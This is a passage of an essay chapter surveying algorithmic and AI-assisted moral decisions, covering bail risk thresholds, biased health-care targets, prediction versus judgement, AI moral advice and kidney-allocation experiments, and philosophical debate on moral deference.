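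But the formula assumes that detaining a person who would have offended is always right. Jail harms her whether or not she would have offended. Let D be the harm of detaining her and H the harm of her offence. Detention is then better only when pH > D, or p > D/H. (This is the same formula with C1 = D and C2 = H − D, so D = 1 and H = 5 again give a threshold of 0.2.) If the algorithm predicts with certainty that she will steal a sandwich, and she would lose her job if jailed for three weeks, H is smaller than D and she should go free. Even when the prediction is certain, someone must still judge whether the theft or the job loss does more harm.

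### Choosing what to predict

An algorithm's designers must first choose a *target*, the measured outcome they build it to predict or optimise. The Public Safety Assessment's target for future crime is a new arrest, but police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who haven't committed one. A value judgement can be harder to notice in the choice of target than in a threshold, because the choice of target looks like a technical detail.

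The best-known example comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it requires comparing how a patient would do with and without the programme. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and a widely used commercial algorithm measured need by predicting how much a patient's care would cost.

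Obermeyer and colleagues examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted spending, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Without this gap in health at the same score, the Black share of automatically identified patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

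Greater capability wouldn't have solved this problem, because a more accurate forecast of spending would still have been a forecast of unequal spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that more data can even make things worse when an algorithm is trained on a flawed stand-in for the real outcome, a flaw it calls "label bias". For example, police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so a defendant's address may help to predict arrests while revealing little about crime. Adding the address would make the score better at predicting arrests but could make it a worse guide to who is dangerous.

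According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change the target to one that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. By one measure, this removed more than four-fifths of the bias.

One could describe all this as an ordinary measurement error, with no moral disagreement in it. Everybody wanted to help the sickest patients, and spending turned out to be a poor measure of sickness. That is partly right, but hospitals also want to save money, and for that purpose predicted spending is a more natural target. The researchers themselves thought the choice of cost was reasonable on some level. Whether the score went wrong depends on what the programme was for. The improved target involves choices too, since a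 simple count of chronic conditions gives arthritis and heart failure one point each. (A bad target is also one of the better reasons for a doctor to override a score.)

### When cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, presents a model in which better prediction can increase the value of human judgement. It treats advances in AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. It defines judgement as the work of finding out how good or bad an action would be in each possible situation, which takes time and thought. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the situation. As long as judgement isn't too difficult, prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

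In an example with invented numbers, a doctor can give patients a standard treatment, worth 0, or operate. Half the patients have a type of tumour that makes the operation a disaster, worth −10. For the other half, the operation works but leaves them with a weak voice. Half of this second group would find the result well worth it, at +6, and the rest would regret it, at −2. Judgement here means having a long conversation with the patient to find out whether they would regret the result.

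Without a way to predict the tumour type, even a patient who would value a successful operation at 6 faces an average result of (6 − 10)/2 = −2. The doctor therefore never operates, and asking patients what they want adds nothing. Suppose an algorithm then identifies the tumour type perfectly. If the doctor operates on every suitable patient without asking, the average gain is 2 for those patients, or 1 across all patients. If she asks first and operates only on the suitable patients who want it, the average gain across all patients is 1.5, so asking now adds 0.5.

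This is a good reply to the assumption that cheaper forecasts must make the people who work with them redundant, but it holds only under certain conditions. The bail example shows one way it can fail. The judges' views about C1 and C2 mattered most when the forecast was vague. Sharper forecasts turn close calls into obvious ones, so a careful view about close calls becomes less valuable. In a later paper, the three economists conclude that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less.

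It can also fail when good prediction lets an organisation automate the whole decision. A bank that screens card payments for fraud has to decide how many honest customers it is willing to annoy for each fraud it stops. It can decide this once and write the answer into software that screens millions of payments. This works when someone can specify in advance what each outcome is worth. In more complicated settings, there are too many possible situations to do this, so someone has to judge them as they arise. But a machine trained on enough of those judgements may learn to predict them, and the organisation might then no longer need people to make them.

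Even when judgement gains value, the people who used to exercise it may not benefit. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *Power and Prediction* (2022) that once a machine supplies the predictions, the judgement that used to accompany them can move to someone else. Something like this has happened in bail, where whoever sets a county's formula makes a judgement that affects thousands of defendants, while the courtroom judge has less to do. The model also counts any payoff, moral or commercial, so a rise in the value of "judgement" could simply mean that a company pays well for someone who knows what its customers will tolerate.

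### How good the predictions are now

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest between automated forecasters ("bots") and a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

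The tie applies to the best bots as a team. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, and professionals took the four highest places on the individual leaderboard. A separate contest, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at this kind of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from them. One has moved ahead of the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

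These results are strong evidence for the predictive half of premise 2, though they don't transfer directly to bail or medicine. A forecaster can read a lot of news about a company's sales, whereas a court file may contain very little about whether one defendant will appear in court. The organisers also make the contests' value judgements by choosing the questions and the scoring rule. The bots only estimate how likely events are, so one could win every season without assessing whether the events it predicted were good or bad.

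### Machines as moral advisers

Language models do offer moral views, and people think highly of those views. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 Americans to rate answers to 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters found the advice of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*).

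This result deserves weight even though the judges were ordinary people, because the dilemmas were real, Appiah is about as expert as anyone, and the model has since become obsolete. But the experiment measured only how good the advice seemed. The Decoder notes that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did, which may explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* similarly attributes a model's advantage over university undergraduates in an earlier experiment to the way it wrote. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that tests of this kind should be treated with some skepticism, given how difficult the columnist's questions are.

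Events eventually show which forecasts were right. Moral advice has no equivalent test, so researchers who distrust ratings need another measure, such as consistency, because the right answer to a dilemma can't depend on how the question is phrased. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested the consistency of four models from 2024, including GPT-4o. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how they reworded dilemmas so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to another. The models leaned towards "no" in both, so the wording could reverse their advice. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

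This fault may be temporary. The researchers found it in a version of Llama, Meta's open model, that had been trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training. So it seems to come from how companies make models agreeable to users, and a company that tested for it could presumably reduce it. The finding still shows that people can like a model's advice while missing something badly wrong with it, but it doesn't show whether they follow the advice.

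### Who gets the kidney

Deciding which of two patients gets a kidney is a harder test of valuation, because both need it. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine language models choices that human volunteers had faced in earlier experiments. When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney. They agreed less about dependants. Most people preferred the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, preferred the one with fewer.

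People and models differed more when the patients varied in several ways at once. In one experiment, 289 people compared patients who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or had a history of cancer. They tended to care more about age than drinking, but they made trade-offs, and might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and two other models always chose the lighter drinker. These four models considered other characteristics only when the patients were the same on the one they put first.

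The models' answers also varied less than people's. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the models. The human answers came from many people, while each model is a single system, but Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison because a hospital would probably consult one system repeatedly. Its patients would then get the same answer every time, even on questions that divide the public. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did. This isn't necessarily to people's credit, since Hosseini suggests in a university article, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), that they may flip coins to avoid being responsible for the choice.

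Newer models gave very different answers in a follow-up. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations, running some both with and without extended reasoning. The question was which of two patients should get a kidney, one who had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, or one who had not. About 68% of people gave it to the patient without the habit. Models using extended reasoning did so only 9% of the time, and the others did so 25% of the time. Most of the models chose to decide at random instead.

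The models rated patients' responsibility for such habits at 4.43 out of 5 on average, almost the same as the human figure of 4.42. But they rated allocating a kidney on that basis as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Most of the models that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly had mentioned that responsibility in their reasoning before answering, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. If anything, more reasoning moved the models further from the human answer.

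So the earlier finding about indecision doesn't describe language models in general. Hosseini and colleagues think the new scenario explains the change, because it made the patients identical except for a factor the models treat as irrelevant. Choosing a lottery because the only difference shouldn't count is a firm moral position. Claims that AI always fixates on one factor, or always picks a winner, need similar caution.

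Neither experiment shows that the models judge badly, since the volunteers, who had no particular medical training and came mostly from Western countries, may have been wrong. Ethicists disagree about whether a history of drinking should lower a patient's priority, and someone who thinks it shouldn't would say that the newer models did better than the public. The experiments show that people and models can agree on the facts, and even on who is to blame, and still disagree about what to do. Models also disagree with each other. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, so two hospitals that bought different software might ration organs by different moral principles.

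A single hospital could have a similar problem over time. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It leaves open whether this happened because of the developers' own views or because adding up benefits is easier to put into practice than respecting rights. Either way, installing an update could change who a hospital treats without anyone there deciding that it should.

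### Predicting what people would judge

One response is to train models to predict human judgements. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 3,960 human decisions about kidney allocation. The best model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 58% to 77%. The retrained models also started to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

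More capable models might well do better, and that would turn valuation into another prediction problem, but somebody would still have to choose whose judgements to predict. For example, a medical ethicist trained an early system called MedEthEx by rating how strongly duties such as respect for autonomy and avoiding harm applied in various cases, and by picking the right response in each. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and that the most it could offer was an approximation of its own trainer's advice. A modern model can learn from thousands of people who disagree, but its designers still have to decide whether it should follow the majority, the experts or the patients on the waiting list.

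People's existing judgements may also be a poor target for prediction. A system trained on American doctors' decisions in 1950 would have learned to keep cancer diagnoses from patients. Doctors later changed their minds, partly by arguing about the kinds of cases the system would have decided.

### Calculation and acting for reasons

This last point is close to the main worry in Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum's *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*. They distinguish judgement from "reckoning", the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's term for processing data by calculation and fixed rules. Reckoning can use only values that someone has set beforehand, whereas people exercising judgement imagine what each option would be like and work out, as they go, which values are at stake. They argue that during the COVID-19 pandemic some countries let figures such as the infection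 rate determine their measures, while others kept questioning the data and weighing the social and economic harms. They fear that people will mistake reckoning for judgement and let it take over. Morality would then become poorer, because people revise it by making decisions and living with the results.

Their description fits the bail threshold very well, because somebody chose C1 and C2 before the woman was arrested. It fits recent language models less well. In the follow-up kidney experiment, the models held patients much less responsible if the patients couldn't have known that their habit was dangerous, although nobody had entered a number for ignorance. Whether patients could have known hardly affected the human volunteers' judgements. Moser and colleagues could reply that training had still fixed the weight, but upbringing fixes many human moral reactions too. Their worry about deskilling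 doesn't depend on this point and, if anything, gets stronger as machines improve.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise a different objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which is about weapons that select their own targets. They doubt that moral judgement can be reduced to rules for a machine to follow, but their objection applies even to a machine that always did the right thing. They imagine a racist who joins an army to kill people of a certain ethnicity but obeys every law of war. He behaves exactly like a good soldier, yet there seems to be something wrong with sending him to fight. A machine doesn't have his hatred, but it doesn't act for good reasons either. They conclude that this counts against using it for such decisions, though saving enough lives could outweigh the objection.

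Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, extends this kind of objection well beyond war. Semler argues that delegating moral decisions to present AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. In Semler's view, these systems lack mental states and moral understanding, so nobody acts for a moral reason when their output decides a case. But Semler also argues that a future AI system could be a moral agent without being conscious.

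How much this matters probably depends on the decision. A patient who gets a kidney from a sound allocation system may not care whether anything in it understood her situation, and the people who designed and adopted the system may have had excellent reasons. Human officials also often do the right thing out of habit or fear of their manager. This argument is more convincing for punishment, where part of the purpose is for a community to condemn what somebody did. The objection suggests that results are only part of what makes a moral decision good, but that doesn't refute premise 2 if "better" refers only to results.

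### Moral judgement without human judgement

Suppose a future system can do the valuing. It reads the whole bail file, notices the mother, asks whether a neighbour could look after her for a few days, and recommends release for the reasons a thoughtful judge would give. The judge signs without reading it. This displaces human judgement, though the system may have exercised moral judgement itself. The woman's situation has received more attention than a three-minute hearing would have given it, and far more than a bail schedule could.

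What is lost when an algorithm displaces human judgement depends on whether the algorithm is crude or morally competent. Critics can object that a crude algorithm overlooks what matters. If the algorithm is morally competent, they would have to argue instead that a person should have made the decision, that citizens should have chosen the values behind it, or that judges are losing an ability the courts still need.

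It would need that ability to tell whether the system is competent. A court can check the system's forecasts by counting how many defendants came back, but to check whether the system gave the mother the right weight, somebody has to think about how much she matters.

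## Moral deference: taking a machine's word on right and wrong

Somebody who can't or won't think about how much the mother matters can take the system's word for it instead. Premise 3 of the displacement argument is that people and institutions already do this, even if they don't call it that. Officials who work with scores face pressures of their own, but psychologists can test the premise quite directly for individuals by giving people a moral question, showing them a machine's answer, and seeing whether they change theirs.

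### Deferring and being persuaded

People can change their answer after consulting a chatbot without deferring to it. Suppose Priya has promised to go to a friend's birthday dinner and then gets the chance to see her favourite band the same evening. She asks a chatbot, which tells her to go to the dinner. If she goes because the chatbot said so, she has deferred to it. But suppose the chatbot asks how many guests there are and, when she says only four, points out that her absence would be obvious and hurtful. If Priya sees for herself that this matters more than the concert, the chatbot has persuaded her, and she could explain her choice without mentioning it.

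*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates the difference with examples from outside morality. Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases believe it because a physicist told them. Someone who decides against buying an expensive mountain bike after a friend mentions that the ride to work is flat and paved has weighed a reason, one that would be good even if the friend knew nothing about bikes. People can also combine the two, for instance by giving a reason extra weight because they trust the person who offered it.

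*Moral deference* is taking someone else's word on a question of right and wrong. The philosophers who worry about it generally don't object to persuasion, which is the purpose of sermons and ethics books. So it matters whether people who consult a machine are deferring to it or being persuaded by it.

### Three experiments on everyday dilemmas

In the first experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas about whether to help someone else or benefit oneself. In one, the owner of an old laptop has agreed to sell it to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that a buyer online would pay $300. Before answering, participants read four sentences of advice arguing for either the altruistic or the selfish option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, supposedly a philosopher with a PhD. People who had read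 selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale than people who had read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference to this effect, even though participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

The second experiment, with 490 people, varied how good the adviser seemed. Participants answered a dilemma and then put questions to a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the helpful version's quality about 71 points higher on a 100-point scale. Everyone then saw advice from the first experiment about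 the original dilemma and answered it again. Answers moved by 18.5 points on average, and the adviser's earlier performance made no detectable difference.

That average counts movement in any direction, including away from the advice. Landes and colleagues' statistical model gives a better idea of the net effect. In it, selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version of AdviceAI gave it. Altruistic advice moved them only about 6 to 11 points the other way, perhaps because most people already leaned towards altruism and had less room to move. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) found a similar imbalance in how people behave. Advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, but advice to be honest didn't make them more honest.

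The third experiment, with 663 people, tested whether the advice influenced people because of the reasons it gave. Everyone used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then read a selfish recommendation. One group got the same supporting reasons as before. Another got a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which was equally long but gave no reasons. The rest got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, or that fortune-telling squirrels predict great things for people who hold out for more.

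The experiment found no clear evidence that good reasons made the recommendation more persuasive. Answers moved about 7 points towards the selfish option when the recommendation came without reasons and, going by the reported averages, about 10 points when it came with good ones, a difference that chance could explain. When the reasons were absurd, answers moved 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and recommend caution about it. At the very least, the absurd reasons seem to have stopped the advice from persuading people.

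### Deference or a quick check

Landes and colleagues conclude that people do defer to the advice, but case by case. Participants glance at it and, if nothing looks wrong, shift their judgement towards it without working out whether it is right. The researchers compare this with running code after checking it only for obvious faults.

Deference normally depends on the source, but these participants were swayed just as much by an adviser that had recently recommended potted plants. Respect for AdviceAI therefore doesn't explain their deference, and they seem to have deferred more to the recommendation itself than to its source.

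It is also possible that participants didn't defer much at all. An extra $100 is an obvious reason to sell the laptop online, and the version without reasons still mentioned both prices. Participants could have supplied the argument themselves and treated the recommendation as permission to act on it. The experiment can't rule this out, because its "good reasons" included little that people couldn't have thought of themselves. A better test would use a dilemma in which the best argument is hard to find. If a bare recommendation still swayed people as much, they couldn't be responding to an argument they had already thought of.

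In the two groups without absurd reasons, participants' average rating fell from 25 to 17 on a scale from −50 to 50, where positive scores are altruistic. The average participant still thought that the uncle should get his laptop, so participants were some way from handing over the decision.

A famous and much harder dilemma produced larger effects. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed 1,269 Americans a ChatGPT answer for or against pushing him, with or without its supporting argument, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. These are the percentages who then thought it right to push:

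| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and neither the argument nor the source had a significant effect. ChatGPT generated the advice in December 2022, in its first weeks, and had stopped taking sides on this dilemma by the time the researchers wrote up their results. But the finding is about how people respond to advice, and it is consistent with what Landes and colleagues later found with different dilemmas. In the published version, *Justification optional*, the researchers suggest that advice may offer an easy way out of a moral dilemma. If so, a chatbot makes that way out available at any hour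 but has no special power over people.

### When reasons do make a difference

An experiment in Moscow appears to contradict all this. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had done so. In the Moscow study, 165 participants responded to moral dilemmas. A control group did so without outside influence, while the others answered aloud after hearing a group of actors on a video call, an "AI" that stated only its choice, or one that also gave a sentence or two of justification. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what people normally consider right.

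The AI that gave reasons influenced participants clearly more than the one that didn't, and about as much as the human majority. On the study's index, where a lower number means more conformity, the human majority scored 1.12, the AI with reasons 1.23 and the AI without reasons 1.56. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group that faced the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. People seem to have gone along with the human majority to avoid standing out, while those who followed the AI that gave reasons mostly kept its answer in private.

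One explanation for the difference is that reasons matter most when a recommendation looks wrong without them. People can understand selling a laptop to the highest bidder or sacrificing one person to save five, even if they would refuse to do it, but the answers in the Moscow recordings struck people as odd. In interviews, participants who had heard only the answers often decided that the AI was faulty, and one said it had "not been fully trained yet". Participants who had heard the justifications described it as well informed about ethics. If this explanation is right, people make a quick check in both experiments, and a short justification helps a strange answer pass it. Explanations may then fail to protect people from machines, since a plausible sentence could make a bad recommendation more acceptable.

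This explanation is only a guess, though, and the Moscow study is weak evidence for it. Each group had about 40 people, and the paper describes the scripted answers in one place as following strict moral rules and in another as pushing people away from them, so it is hard to know which answers seemed strange, or why.

### Aversion to moral machines

People usually say no when researchers ask them whether machines should make moral decisions. This is a form of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject or distrust algorithmic advice that is as good as or better than human advice. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, by Dietvorst and Bartels, traces part of this aversion to a belief that algorithms are more likely than people to maximise some measured outcome and ignore everything else. Participants considered seven decisions by a health insurer, from choosing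 who gets an advertisement to deciding whether to pay for a prescribed medicine, and for all seven they expected this more of an algorithm than of an employee. They also said they would be more inclined to change insurers if an algorithm took over a decision they saw as moral. On a scale from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch), the average was 1.8 for advertisements and 3.4 for medicines.

If people object to maximising, they should also object when humans do it. In a final study of about 1,600 people, Dietvorst and Bartels described an employee who would decide which medicines to cover. The average inclination to switch was 2.10 for this employee, and 2.66 when the company trained the employee to maximise measurable outcomes. For an algorithm, it was 2.91 with no mention of maximising and 3.08 with it. So people dislike maximising whoever does it, and they assume that a machine does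 it unless told otherwise. But the inclination to switch was still higher for the algorithm than for the employee with the same instructions, so the dislike of maximising doesn't explain all of the aversion to algorithms.

People are also suspicious of moral advice from AI. Across four studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when they gave utilitarian advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human who had made the same decision. Their picture of AI may be outdated. Most of the newer language models in the kidney experiments chose recipients by lot rather than by patients' habits, which a strict utilitarian would be unlikely to do.

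People are less averse to a machine's moral advice when they can read it. In a 2024 experiment, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral evaluations without telling them who had written them. The participants preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those of undergraduates. They could also identify GPT-4's evaluations more often than chance would allow, perhaps because they were so well written. In that sense, GPT-4 failed what the researchers called a modified moral Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's.

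*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice on 20 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column with advice from GPT-4, which was asked to imitate his style. In a pilot study, a panel of academics and clergy who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, too close to half to show a clear preference. The main study split 642 people into three groups. Those who saw only the dilemma and chose an adviser picked the human 72.6% of the time. Those who read both pieces of advice with the authors' names preferred the human's 53.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those who read them without names.

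The large first drop is not clear evidence that seeing good advice cures aversion, because the question changed along with the information. The first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, whereas the other groups said which advice was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the drop. The second and third groups answered the same question, and comparing them implies that labelling advice "AI" reduces the share of people who find it more useful by about seven percentage points.

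According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah told the researchers that the AI was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". If he is right, people may prefer its advice partly because it matches what their culture already believes. That would make the advice comfortable to follow but a poor guide wherever the culture is wrong.

### Why people follow advisers they distrust

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that its 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, yet shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when that advice followed moral rules and didn't simply add up benefits. A doctoral dissertation by Wolff reports four studies in which AI and human advice had similar effects on people's moral decisions.

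These findings conflict less than they appear to, because trusting an adviser is different from accepting one piece of its advice. People who rate their trust in an adviser are judging everything it might say, including answers nobody has seen. A participant can accept one sensible paragraph without making that broader judgement. In Wolff's studies, how helpful people found the advice predicted whether they changed their decision. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* makes the same contrast in its title.

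People may also follow advice first and justify it afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice about the trolley, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the source as less of a moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but they rated the identical advice as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues think this fits rationalisation, in which people who have just followed a source they don't respect can make sense of their choice by deciding that the source made a good point.

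People also don't necessarily notice that they are following advice. An earlier experiment, reported in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), found that people underestimated ChatGPT's influence on them. One of the researchers told the University of Southern Denmark that participants said what they would have judged without the advice, and most thought they would have judged the same way. But these supposedly independent judgements also differed depending on which advice people had read.

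That result gives us reason to doubt people who say a machine didn't influence them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. When they agreed with it, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Those may have been their actual reasons, but people who had adopted the robot's view without noticing would probably have said the same.

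So surveys showing distrust don't refute premise 3, and warning labels may not do much to protect people. But the experiments are limited too, because they gave advice to people who hadn't asked for it. They don't show whether many people seek moral advice from chatbots in daily life, or whether more do so as the systems improve. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that among 695 Americans, the more religious were more open to moral advice from AI, mainly because they were more inclined to seek moral guidance from many sources. In Harari's history, God loses authority long before data gains it, but these participants seem willing to consult both religious sources and AI.

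Premise 3 is therefore true of individuals in a modest form. Machine advice changes many people's moral answers, often without their weighing the reasons for it. But human advice has much the same effect, so these experiments provide no evidence that people treat machines as a higher authority. The change would still matter if moral deference were itself a problem.

### The case against moral deference

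Most people see nothing odd in believing a doctor about a drug dose or a mechanic about a gearbox, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong purely because a reliable friend said so. Philosophers who think this oddness reveals a fault in moral deference are called pessimists, and they disagree about what the fault is.

Alison Hills argued in a 2009 article that a person who defers may gain moral knowledge but not *moral understanding*, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to a new case. If Priya goes to the dinner because a chatbot told her to, she may know that she ought to go, but she can't say whether she would still have to go if there were forty guests, or if the friend had cancelled on her twice. Hills thinks understanding matters because good people do the right thing for the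 reasons that make it right, and because people owe each other justifications. Someone who misses a friend's dinner owes the friend a better reason than that a chatbot advised it. Hills doesn't object to people using advice as material for their own thinking, but the experiments found little sign that people use chatbots' advice this way.

Robert Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) describes an imaginary tool, Google Morals, that is close to a modern chatbot. A user types in a moral question and gets the right answer. Howell worries that relying on it may show that a person lacks virtue, and may also stop her from developing it. A kind person believes she should visit a sick neighbour, but she also notices that the neighbour is ill, feels concern, and would be uneasy about staying away. A belief taken from Google Morals comes without those habits of attention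 and feeling.

*The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (Sarah McGrath, 2009) distinguishes deference about facts from deference about morality. Believing a vegetarian friend who knows more about how farmers treat pigs is ordinary deference about facts. Deference is purely moral when two people agree on the facts and one still takes the other's word about what is wrong. McGrath saw this as a puzzle for anyone who believes in objective moral truths. If such truths exist, some people are presumably better at finding them, and relying on those people should be no stranger than relying on a good mechanic. Part of her answer is that moral experts are hard to identify. Moral advice can't be checked against events as forecasts can, so a person can only compare the adviser's verdicts with her own moral views, which she already doubted when she asked. Of the pessimists' arguments, this is probably the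 most damaging to the case for deferring to AI, because greater capability doesn't remove the problem.

Landes and colleagues also object to language models in particular because they produce likely text without any commitment to its truth. This objection seems weaker, since a thermometer has no commitment to truth either, and people rightly rely on it because someone has tested it. If people could test moral advice, the adviser's lack of sincerity would matter much less.

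### The case for it

David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) starts from the risk of wronging other people. Suppose a man has supported several wars and later realized each time that he was wrong, while his friend Alice judged them correctly from the start. Now his government proposes another war, and he and Alice disagree again. Enoch thinks the man should defer to her. If he insists on his own judgement, he is more likely to support something terrible, and other people will suffer for his moral independence. Enoch accepts that the man would lack understanding, and that this is a real loss, but thinks it matters less than the lives at stake.

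Paulina Sliwa argued in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that relying on others is no more problematic in morality than elsewhere. People regularly ask friends whether they are being unfair to a colleague or owe somebody an apology, often because they suspect anger or self-interest is distorting their view. Taking the friend's word can be a sign of good character, since it shows that a person cares more about acting well than about working out the answer alone.

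The strength of these defences depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. Enoch's argument is convincing for a judge deciding whether a stranger goes to jail, but much less so for Priya, whose friendship is partly hers to work out. The argument also depends on Alice's record of being right, which the man can recognise because he eventually reached the same conclusions himself. Nobody has such a record for a chatbot that gives opposite advice when the wording of a question changes, as early ChatGPT did on the trolley dilemma. A person who defers to that chatbot takes the moral risk that Enoch wants to avoid. A more consistent system with a long history of advice that people came to endorse on reflection would have a better claim to deference, although the system might have influenced that reflection.

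### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Even someone who accepts deference has to decide how far to defer. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defended what philosophers call the preemption view: when a person has good grounds to think somebody else is more likely to be right, the other's belief should replace her own reasons rather than being added to them. One argument for it is that a person who follows a better judge most of the time, but overrides that judge whenever she feels strongly, will usually do worse than one who always follows. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set their own reasons aside can't notice when an authority says something monstrous. She and others defend the rival view that an authority's verdict is one piece of evidence, perhaps a very weighty one, to consider alongside everything else.

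An example with invented numbers shows where the views part. Suppose an adviser is right about 90% of yes-or-no moral questions, Priya is right about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the adviser is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

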